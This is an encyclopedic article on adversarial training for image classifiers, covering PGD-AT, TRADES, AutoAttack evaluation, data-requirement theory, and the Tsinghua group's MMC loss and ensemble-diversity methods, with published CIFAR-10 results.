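# Adversarial training refinements and diffusion-generated data from Tsinghua researchers and alumni

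## Background: adversarial training, how robustness is scored, and who did the work

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, to make a classifier get it wrong. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) measured one image classifier at 95.34% accuracy on ordinary test images and 0% on altered ones, even though it had been trained with a method meant to protect it. The most durable defense so far is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made to fool its current version. This helps a good deal, but it leaves many test images open to attack and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary ones somewhat.

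Starting in 2018, a group around Jun Zhu at Tsinghua University in Beijing proposed new loss functions, ensembles, training recipes and definitions of robustness for such classifiers. In 2023, a team that included former members of the group set new records by training on images from a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into pictures step by step. A typical paper in this field claims a gain of a few percentage points. Differences in training settings, data, computing power or the choice of test attack can each produce a difference that large, so identifying the source of a gain takes some care.

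Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers.

A threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make to an image. The usual one for CIFAR-10 limits the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. Each value may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness), written 8/255, and all 3,072 values may change at once. The attacker normally also knows the network's weights, so can compute exactly how each value affects the output.

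### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

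Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label, $\delta$ for the change and $\varepsilon$ for the limit. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem (finding the allowed change that increases the loss most), and the outer minimum is the trainer's. The formula covers every allowed change, whereas many earlier defences aimed at one particular attack. If its value is small, no attack within the limit can increase the loss much. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the trainer uses an approximation.

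That approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite the name it climbs:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ for each of the 3,072 values shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker uses only the sign, moving every value by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies $\Pi$, which returns any value outside the limit to the nearest allowed one. For example, a colour value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Suppose PGD starts at a random point in that range, say 125, with a step of 2. If the gradient is positive, the value goes to 127. If it is positive again, the value would go to 129, so the projection brings it back to 128. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps for each training image and then updated the weights on the altered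 image with its true label. This basic form is called PGD-AT. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$.

The evidence that a few steps of PGD come close to the true maximum was experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers, although the points reached were far apart. From this they conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The theorem that justifies the weight update assumes a smooth loss and an exact inner maximum. Neither assumption holds here, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

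Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20). The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned only to predict one fixed class, and the authors widened their CIFAR-10 network tenfold. Wide networks have been standard in the field since. WRN-34-10, for example, is a WideResNet with 34 layers and a width factor of 10. Training them against PGD is slow because every weight update first needs several gradient computations to build the attack. Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown at typically more than tenfold.

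### TRADES

The second standard method, TRADES, starts from a simple piece of bookkeeping. A test image can count as a robust error for two reasons. Either the network gets it wrong with no attack at all, or the network gets it right but has a decision boundary within the attacker's reach. Zhang and colleagues wrote the total as $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$, natural error plus boundary error, and gave each part its own term in the loss:

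$$\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalizes predictions that change under attack by comparing the network's prediction on the clean image with its prediction on the altered one. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for this penalty, which is the usual choice. For two lists of class probabilities $p$ and $q$, the KL divergence is $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the lists agree and grows as they differ more.

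At $x'=x$ the two predictions are identical and the penalty's gradient is zero, so PGD starts from a tiny random perturbation of $x$; otherwise it would never move. The penalty doesn't use the true label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images, which became useful once researchers began adding images to the training set.

The weight $1/\lambda$ on the extra term controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on ResNet-18, a smaller, 18-layer network, robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. On WRN-34-10 with a weight of 6, they reported 56.61% under PGD-20, against 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) point to later benchmarks in which plain PGD-AT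 makes up this gap of nearly ten points by stopping training earlier.

TRADES is named after the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The paper illustrates it with a line divided into stripes, each as wide as the attacker's reach and belonging to the opposite class from its neighbours. A classifier that labels every point correctly can be successfully attacked at every point, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the line, but an attacker cannot change its answer, so its robust error is 50%. The example shows that the two goals can conflict, but it depends on the true class changing within the attacker's reach, and a change of 8/255 does not normally turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog.

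### Why the choice of attack decides the score

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack. The attack has to be named because the score depends on it. The true figure would be the accuracy under the best possible attack, but any real attack misses some adversarial examples. Barring a bug, every published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack sets that bound too high.

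The size of the effect shows up when the same network faces two attacks:

| Network | Source | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, PGD-AT | Mądry and colleagues | 56.1% (FGSM) | 45.8% (PGD-20) |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES with weight 1 | Zhang and colleagues | 84.41% (L-BFGS) | 49.14% (PGD-20) |
| ResNet-18, PGD-AT | Pang and colleagues | 53.58% (PGD-10) | 48.51% (AutoAttack) |
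| WRN-34-10, PGD-AT | Pang and colleagues | 56.60% (PGD-10) | 52.19% (AutoAttack) |

L-BFGS, in the second row, is an early attack that uses a general-purpose optimization method. Testing only with it would have overstated that network's robust accuracy by 35 points. Adding steps to a single attack changes the score much less. When Zhang and colleagues raised PGD from 20 steps to 1,000, the figure fell only from 49.14% to 48.90%. Different attacks find weaknesses that a longer run of one attack misses, which is some evidence against reading too much into the 2017 conjecture.

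The worst overstatements of robustness come from gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attack without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then fails to find them, and the network appears robust. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested a batch of such defences with attacks designed to get around the masking. Zhang and colleagues list five of the defences tested on CIFAR-10. Those defences had robust accuracy between 0% and 15% under the attacks. An attack designed for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

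Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and some teams may try harder than others. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) offered a common minimum test, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings for every defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. One maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a loss based on the gaps between the network's raw class scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches without using gradients, which makes it a check on gradient masking. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Different attacks can succeed on different images, so the combined score can be well below the score for any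 single attack.

A weak test can also make comparisons between methods misleading, which is worse for judging new methods than overstating every method's robustness equally. Pang and colleagues tried limiting the training attack to fewer steps early in training and allowing more later. In one version, clean accuracy on ResNet-18 rose from 82.52% to 86.56%. Robust accuracy fell only slightly under PGD-10, from 53.58% to 53.22%, but it fell from 48.51% to 46.04% under AutoAttack.

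*RobustBench* (2020) built a standardized benchmark and a library of models around this kind of test, and its public leaderboard ranks robust classifiers mainly by AutoAttack accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but criticizes it for listing only robust models, so readers cannot see from the leaderboard how much clean accuracy each one loses compared with an ordinary network. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, describe AutoAttack as reliable for deterministic defences such as adversarial training. Defences that add randomness or process the image at test time also need to be tested with an adaptive attack.

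Few papers repeat their training runs to see how much scores vary by chance, because each run takes so much compute. Wang and colleagues trained one WRN-28-10 five times and got 63.35% under AutoAttack, with a spread of 0.12 points. If that is typical, a one-point gap between two otherwise identical recipes is unlikely to be luck, but recipes in separate papers are rarely that closely matched.

### The argument that robustness needs more data

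Better attacks explain why early robustness scores were too high, but not why the corrected scores were so low. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported that a wide network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 could fit its training images completely even under attack, yet had only 47% robust accuracy on test images, compared with about 87% clean accuracy. They suggested that 50,000 training images may be too few, and proved a version of this for a distribution simple enough to work out by hand.

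Their Gaussian model has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and an unknown vector $\theta^*$ with $d$ coordinates and length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. A data point $x$ is $y\theta^*$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ in each coordinate, where $c$ is a small constant. When $d$ is large, any single coordinate carries almost no information about the class, so a classifier has to combine all of them.

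One labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The classifier sets $w=yx$ and labels a new point by the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For a new point of the positive class, this score averages about $d$ and varies randomly by about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}=c^2d$. When $c$ is small, this variation is well below $d$, so the sign is correct at least 99% of the time, however large $d$ is.

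An attacker who can move each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ does best by pushing each one against the sign of the matching entry of $w$, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. After one example, $w$ is mostly noise, with entries of size about $\sigma$, so the attack lowers the score by roughly $\varepsilon\sigma d$ and succeeds once $\varepsilon\sigma$ exceeds 1. The noise did little harm to ordinary accuracy because it mostly cancelled out, but the attacker makes it all add up in one direction. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in $w$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ and the drop in score to about $\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt{n}$. The classifier is safe once $n$ exceeds about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

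Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples suffice for a robust error of at most 1%, for $\varepsilon$ up to a quarter. They also proved that the number cannot be reduced much. With at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, which is no better than always naming the same class. The proof uses the best estimate of $\theta^*$ that can be made from $n$ examples. When $n is small, every coordinate of this estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of zero, so the attacker can subtract the estimate from points of one class and add it to points of the other. The $n$ examples then contain no information that would let any algorithm tell the two classes apart.

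For a fixed $\varepsilon$, robust learning needs more examples than standard learning by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. The theorem gives a rate of growth but does not specify the constants, and the $\log d$ in the lower bound, about 8 here, leaves further slack. It therefore does not imply that CIFAR-10 needs 2.75 million images, which is 55 times its 50,000 training images.

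The result for two Gaussian clouds may not apply to photographs, and the same paper gives the best reason for caution. Its second model uses coordinates that are always $+1$ or $-1$, each agreeing with the class pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate back to $+1$ or $-1$ removes any change smaller than 1, and then one example is enough for robustness too. So the need for extra data depends on the distribution, and high dimension alone does not cause it. A rounding layer reduced the data needed on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

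Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons the lower bound might not apply to real images. The noise in real images could be much smaller than the model assumes. A learner could also have the right assumptions built in, as convolutional networks partly do, and succeed on the distributions that occur in nature while failing on most of the others the theorem has to cover. Their experiments with real images still suggest that robustness requires more data. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. These experiments used standard networks and standard adversarial training, so they leave open whether a better method could need less data. The theorem also assumes independent draws from the true distribution, so it does not predict whether images from a generative model trained on the same 50,000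 photographs should help. From 2019 on, researchers tested the data explanation directly by adding training images, which they collected at first and later generated.

### The researchers

In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues in Zhu's group (2019) cite the same theorem in their opening argument. They note that new data can be costly to collect, and propose changing the loss to get more out of existing labelled images instead.

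Five researchers recur in the group's work. Tianyu Pang is the first author and Jun Zhu the corresponding author of both that paper and *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. Hang Su, Yinpeng Dong and Xiao Yang are co-authors on the latter. The group's papers from 2018 to 2021 list Tsinghua affiliations. *Bag of Tricks* names the university's Department of Computer Science and Technology and several of its institutes and joint centres, and the 2019 paper on the softmax loss also lists a company, RealAI.

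The affiliations then changed in two stages. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) lists Pang under both Tsinghua and Sea AI Lab, a research laboratory in Singapore. It lists Yang and Zhu under Tsinghua alone, and Min Lin and Shuicheng Yan under Sea AI Lab alone. By the 2023 diffusion paper, Pang had moved to Sea AI Lab, and the only affiliations listed are that lab and Wuhan University. The first author, Zekai Wang of Wuhan, did the work as an intern at Sea AI Lab and shares equal credit with Pang. Chao Du, a co-author of the 2019 paper at Tsinghua, is also an author, now under Sea AI Lab, but Zhu is not.

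## 2018 to 2020: training losses with fixed class centres

Most layers of an image classifier turn the image into a feature, a vector of numbers that summarises it. A final linear layer turns the feature into one score per class. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. By 2018 researchers had worked much more on the layers that compute the feature than on the step that turns it into a prediction. In *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) proposed replacing the final layer with one whose weights are fixed before training.

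They began from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method that models each class as a Gaussian cloud around its own centre, with the same spread for every class. It assigns a new point to the class most likely to have produced it. The statistician Bradley Efron showed in 1975 that if the data really are such clouds, LDA needs fewer training examples than logistic regression, the two-class version of softmax. LDA's robustness is also easy to work out. When two classes are equally common, the boundary lies halfway between their centres, so a typical point's distance from the boundary is about half the distance between the centres. The Mahalanobis distance in the title is the distance between centres, measured in units of the clouds' spread. The closest pair of centres limits robustness, so the best arrangement makes the smallest distance between centres as large as possible.

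The proposal was to fix the ideal centres in feature space, since photographs don't form Gaussian clouds in pixel space, and to train the network to map each class to its own centre.

### Where the centres go

Suppose there are $L$ centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_L$, all of length $r$. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative:

$$0\le\Big\|\sum_i\mu_i\Big\|^2=Lr^2+\sum_{i\ne j}\mu_i\cdot\mu_j$$

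The last sum has $L(L-1)$ terms, so their average is at least $-r^2/(L-1)$. The closest pair has the largest inner product, which is at least the average, so in the best arrangement every pair has an inner product of exactly $-r^2/(L-1)$. This arrangement is a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four.

Pang and colleagues used $r=10$ for CIFAR-10, where $L=10$. The inner product of any two centres is then $-100/9$, or about $-11.1$, so the cosine of the angle between them is $-1/9$ and the angle is about 96.4 degrees. The squared distance is $100+100+22.2=222.2$, so the distance is about 14.9. A feature exactly on its centre is about 7.45 from the nearest boundary.

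A short algorithm builds the centres one axis at a time. The first is $(10,0,0,\dots)$. The second is $(-1.11,\,9.94,\,0,\dots)$, where the first coordinate gives the right inner product with the first centre and the second makes up the remaining length. The algorithm finds each later centre the same way, so ten centres need at least nine dimensions. The researchers chose the length by cross-validation on clean images. If the centres are too short, the clouds overlap, and if they are too long, the network tends to overfit.

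### The 2018 loss and its scores

The first version, MM-LDA, still used cross-entropy. For a feature $z$ with true class $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MM-LDA}}=-\log\frac{e^{-\frac12\|z-\mu_y\|^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\frac12\|z-\mu_l\|^2}}=-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot\mu_y}}{\sum_l e^{z\cdot\mu_l}}$$

The two forms are equal because all the centres have the same length, so the squared lengths cancel. The right-hand form is an ordinary softmax classifier with a frozen final layer.

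Pang and colleagues attacked 32-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with the basic iterative method, an early relative of PGD, allowing each pixel value to move by 0.04 of its full range, or about 10/255. They reported that the MM-LDA network kept 91.2% accuracy, against 5.5% for the softmax network. The MM-LDA network's clean error was slightly higher, at 8.04% against 7.13%. They also tested softmax networks with adversarial training, but they had fine-tuned these on adversarial examples made once from the finished network, which is much weaker than making new ones at every step.

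The same results showed signs that the attack was failing. When the limit rose fivefold, to 0.20, accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 89.7%, although changes that large are easy to see. A targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong class, reduced accuracy to 31.2% at that limit. One likely cause is the scale of the scores. For a feature on its centre, the true class's score exceeds every other score by about 111, so each wrong class has a probability near $10^{-48}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, which makes the cross-entropy gradient zero as well.

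In the group's next paper, *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang and colleagues retested MM-LDA with a better attack, and almost all of the 2018 gain disappeared. At the smaller limit of 8/255, MM-LDA had 9.7% accuracy under untargeted PGD with 50 steps and at most 1% under the targeted version.

### From cross-entropy to squared distance

The same paper keeps the fixed centres but drops the softmax from training. Taking the logarithm in the MM-LDA loss splits it into two terms:

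$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MM-LDA}}=\tfrac12\|z-\mu_y\|^2+\log\sum_l e^{-\frac12\|z-\mu_l\|^2}$$

The first term pulls the feature towards its own centre. The second falls as the feature moves away from the centres in general, including its own, so it partly cancels the pull. The Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss keeps only the first:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMC}}(z,y)=\tfrac12\|z-\mu_y\|^2$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the feature $z$ is $z-\mu_y$, which is zero only at the class centre $\mu_y$. At test time the network picks the class with the nearest centre.

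Training with squared distance alone works only because the centres are fixed. An earlier method, the center loss, used the same formula with centres that moved during training. Used alone, it can be minimised by shrinking all features and centres to zero, which makes the classifier useless, so its inventors had to combine it with cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues squared the distance because squared error gives outliers a lot of weight. This is usually a drawback, but in adversarial training the outliers are the adversarial examples, which the network needs to learn from.

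### The density argument

Pang and colleagues meant the new loss to make up for the suspected shortage of training data. The number of training images is fixed, but the loss affects where their features end up. They argued that if the features of a class lie close together, each one has many neighbours, and there may be "locally sufficient" data for robust learning.

Cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores. With two classes, raising the true class's lead from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from about 0.0067 to 0.000045, and a larger lead cuts it further. No finite feature has zero loss, so features can keep drifting outwards. The authors define sample density to make this precise:

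$$\mathbb{SD}(z)=\frac{\Delta N}{\mathrm{Vol}(\Delta B)}$$

Here $C$ is the loss at $z$, $\Delta B$ is the thin region of feature space where the loss lies between $C$ and $C+\Delta C$, and $\Delta N$ is the number of training features in $\Delta B$.

Theorem 1 covers a general family of softmax losses whose scores are $h_i=-\sigma_i\|z-\mu_i\|^2+B_i$. It considers the training images of class $k$ whose strongest rival is class $k'$, and replaces the sum over all rivals with the strongest one alone. If $\sigma_k\neq\sigma_{k'}$, the points of equal loss form a sphere in the $d$-dimensional feature space, and

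$$\mathbb{SD}(z)\propto\frac{N_{k,k'}\;p_{k,k'}(C)}{\Big[\mathbf{B}_{k,k'}+\dfrac{\log(e^C-1)}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k'}}\Big]^{\frac{d-1}{2}}}$$

Here $N_{k,k'}$ is the number of such images, $p_{k,k'}$ is the distribution of their losses, and $\mathbf{B}_{k,k'}$ doesn't depend on the loss. The bracket is the squared radius of the sphere. When $\sigma_k<\sigma_{k'}$, the radius grows without limit as the loss goes to zero, so the density goes to zero. When $\sigma_k>\sigma_{k'}$, the loss cannot fall below a certain positive value.

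Theorem 2 gives the corresponding result for MMC, where the sphere is centred on $\mu_y$ and has squared radius $2C$:

$$\mathbb{SD}(z)\propto\frac{N_k\;p_k(C)}{C^{\frac{d-1}{2}}}$$

Now the sphere shrinks as the loss falls, and the density rises very quickly. The exponent should be $(d-2)/2$, because the proof multiplies the sphere's surface by $\Delta C$ when the shell's thickness is $\Delta C/\sqrt{2C}$, but this doesn't affect the argument. The count also rises from $N_{k,k'}$ to $N_k$, on average from 500 to 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, mostly because Theorem 1 splits each class by its strongest competing class.

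A bigger problem is that Theorem 1 excludes the case $\sigma_k=\sigma_{k'}$, which includes both ordinary cross-entropy and MM-LDA. In that case the surfaces of equal loss are flat, and the authors can say only that the loss gives no explicit control over density. So the theorem doesn't prove that standard training spreads features thinly.

Later experiments suggest that in one important sense it does the opposite. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, reports that when an ordinary classifier is trained further after it fits all its training images, the features of each class contract towards a single point and the class means tend towards a regular simplex. For ten classes, this is the same 96.4-degree arrangement that Pang and colleagues computed in advance. The effect is much weaker on test images and concerns the arrangement of the features more than their absolute scale, so it doesn't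 contradict the theorems, but it does suggest that the two losses differ less sharply than the paper implies.

### Does density make a classifier robust?

Even if MMC packs features tightly, the classifier is robust only if a small change to the image moves its feature a small distance, which sample density doesn't measure. For example, doubling every feature and every centre divides the density by $2^d$ but doesn't change which centre is nearest for any image, so the robustness stays the same.

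An image's robustness depends on how much the network stretches distances. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has length 1.74. A feature at its class centre is 7.45 from the nearest boundary, so the image is safe if the network never stretches such a change by more than about 4.3 times. The MMC loss on clean images does not limit the stretching, because it constrains only the features of the training images, not those of nearby images.

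Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy until the training features had collapsed to the simplex, then attacked the same training images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though the features had been tightly packed and ideally spaced before the attack. The attack moved features from their own class's corner of the simplex to near another corner, and in targeted attacks the average feature pointed in almost the same direction as the chosen class's corner. Random noise of similar size barely changed the arrangement.

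Dense features arranged in a simplex aren't necessary for robustness either. Su and colleagues found that networks trained with PGD-AT formed a simplex for both clean and attacked images, but TRADES produced robust networks without one. These experiments didn't use the MMC loss, which might help by changing the layers before the feature, but they do show that dense features don't guarantee robust predictions in general.

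Adversarial training applies the loss to attacked images too. Pang and colleagues point out that if the MMC loss includes both a clean image and its adversarial version, pulling both features to one centre also pulls them towards each other. The code on the group's page, *Max-Mahalanobis Training*, uses only the adversarial versions in adversarial training, so this argument applies less directly in practice. It is still a better reason to expect robustness than density is.

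### The authors' own tests

With no guarantee from the theory, the case for MMC rests on its test results. Pang and colleagues knew that attacks based on cross-entropy worked poorly against their networks, so they adapted the attacks to the new loss. Untargeted PGD maximised the distance from the true class's centre, and targeted PGD minimised the distance to a chosen wrong one. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a 32-layer ResNet, with 50 attack steps and a limit of 8/255:

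| Training | Clean accuracy | Targeted PGD | Untargeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | at most 1% | 3.6% |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3% | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| MMC, ideal centres | 92.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% |
| Adversarial training on targeted attacks, cross-entropy | 83.7% | 69.8% | 47.8% |
| Adversarial training on targeted attacks, MMC | 83.0% | 67.0% | 53.5% |
| Adversarial training on untargeted attacks, cross-entropy | 80.9% | 69.4% | 53.9% |
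| Adversarial training on untargeted attacks, MMC | 81.8% | 70.1% | 55.0% |

Without adversarial training, MMC raised accuracy under the untargeted attack by 21.2 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Random centres of the same length gave 14.8 of those points, so most of the gain came from pulling features to fixed points, and the ideal spacing added the remaining 6.4. The authors took the result for random centres as evidence that density itself helps, but it fits any explanation in which squared distance to a fixed target makes the network harder to attack, whether in general or only with this attack.

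Adversarial training shrinks MMC's advantage over cross-entropy. Under untargeted PGD, MMC led by 5.7 points when both were trained on targeted attacks and by 1.1 points when both were trained on untargeted attacks. Cross-entropy trained on untargeted attacks slightly outscored MMC trained on targeted ones, so changing the training attack improved the score about as much as changing the loss.

The attack objective is a weak point in these tests. An attack can maximise the distance from the right centre without crossing a decision boundary. For example, a feature at $\mu_y$ can move straight outwards to $3\mu_y$, which greatly increases the loss, and the classifier still gives the right answer. The paper's appendix describes an objective that is better at causing errors because it also rewards getting closer to the nearest wrong centre, but the paper uses it only for a different attack, Carlini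 and Wagner's search for the smallest successful change. Under that attack, the untargeted changes needed averaged 0.17 in length for MMC and 0.07 for cross-entropy. This is a real improvement, but adversarial training with cross-entropy raised the length needed to at least 0.63.

The PGD scores suggest that the untargeted attack was missing adversarial examples. Any image that a targeted attack pushes into a wrong class also counts as a success for an untargeted attack, so a good untargeted attack should reduce accuracy at least as much. On CIFAR-100, the MMC network's accuracy was 21.9% under untargeted PGD but only 15.1% under targeted PGD. On CIFAR-10 with the limit doubled to 16/255, the figures were 17.5% and 13.4%. Pang and colleagues saw little change on CIFAR-10 when they increased the attack from 50 steps to 100 and 200, but extra steps don't correct an objective that moves the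 attack in the wrong direction.

They also checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope of the loss by evaluating the network at random nearby images instead of using the network's gradients. A larger batch of these images gives a better estimate. Under ten untargeted steps, the MMC network kept 57% accuracy with a batch of 128, but accuracy fell to 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192. The 57% therefore mostly reflected noise in the estimate, yet the paper's main comparison of losses under SPSA uses the batch of 128.

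Pang and colleagues saw the decline as a good sign because the accuracy was converging on the 36.0% they had measured with ten-step PGD, so the black-box attack was not finding anything that PGD had missed using the true gradients. This is fair evidence that the gradients of the MMC loss were accurate. But SPSA used the same objective as PGD, so the agreement could not show whether following those gradients was the best way to cause a mistake. Accuracy had also already fallen to 24.8% under 50 steps of PGD.

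The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020. In its conclusion, Pang and colleagues claimed "reliable robustness even under strong adaptive attacks", clean accuracy comparable to that of cross-entropy, little extra computation and compatibility with adversarial training. The code page also says the models are more robust "without hurting clean accuracy". In *Robust Machine Learning in the Adversarial Setting*, slides for a graduate seminar at Tsinghua, Pang lists the approach as an answer to the shortage of training data, alongside adding labelled or unlabelled images.

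## 2019 to 2020: diverse ensembles and mixup at test time

Besides the MMC loss, which changed how a single network learns, Pang, Zhu and others at Tsinghua proposed two defences in 2019 that average several predictions and don't require adversarial training. The first trains a few networks together so that their predictions for the wrong classes differ. The second uses one network and averages its predictions over blends of the input with other images. Both rely on adversarial examples losing their effect when the network or the image changes slightly.

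### Why adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another trained for the same task, even when the attacker has never seen the second network. Researchers call this transfer. An ordinary ensemble pools the predictions of several networks, but transfer limits how much this improves robustness, because one change to the image can fool most of the networks at once.

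The overlap seems to come from training. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the attack directions of two untrained networks on the same image tend to be perpendicular, as random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly always are. Mądry and colleagues found that trained networks that started from different random weights had somewhat correlated loss gradients on the same image.

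One explanation is geometric. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that different models' decision boundaries lie close together in every kind of direction they tried. According to a survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the gap between two models' boundaries is on average smaller than the distance from an image to either one, so a change that carries an image a little way past one boundary will often carry it past the other. Another explanation concerns what networks learn. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. Networks trained on the same photographs learn many of the same patterns, and an attack that alters those patterns fools all of them.

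Tramèr and colleagues also constructed cases in which attacks don't transfer. They took this as a sign that models might be defended against transferred attacks even if they remain vulnerable to direct ones.

### The ADP regularizer

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) wanted the members of an ensemble to differ enough to stop adversarial examples from transferring between them. Older ensemble methods encouraged members to make different mistakes, which suits weak classifiers but lowers accuracy when every member is already right most of the time. They therefore encouraged members to differ only in their predictions for the wrong classes.

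Let $F^k$ be the list of class probabilities from member $k$, with $K$ members and $L$ classes, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the average of these lists. For a training image with true class $y$, delete entry $y$ from each $F^k$ and rescale the remaining $L-1$ numbers to a vector of length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix $\tilde M$, and the ensemble diversity is

$$\mathbb{ED}=\det(\tilde M^{\top}\tilde M)$$

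This is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. It is 0 when two members divide probability among the incorrect classes in the same proportions, and 1 when all the vectors are perpendicular.

With two members at an angle $\phi$, the calculation is short:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&\cos\phi\\ \cos\phi&1\end{pmatrix}=1-\cos^2\phi=\sin^2\phi$$

Suppose the image shows a cat. One member splits its remaining probability equally between dog and frog, and the other between frog and truck. They share one class out of two, so the cosine is 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and the diversity is 0.75. If the second member moved the probability it gave to frog to bird instead, the vectors would be perpendicular and the diversity would be 1.

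The adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) regularizer adds the logarithm of this quantity to the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the probabilities are spread out:

$$\mathrm{ADP}_{\alpha,\beta}=\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{F})+\beta\log\mathbb{ED}$$

Training minimises the sum of the members' cross-entropy losses minus ADP. The logarithm penalises near-agreement heavily. It is $-0.29$ at 60 degrees, about $-3.5$ at 10 degrees, and falls without limit as the angle approaches zero.

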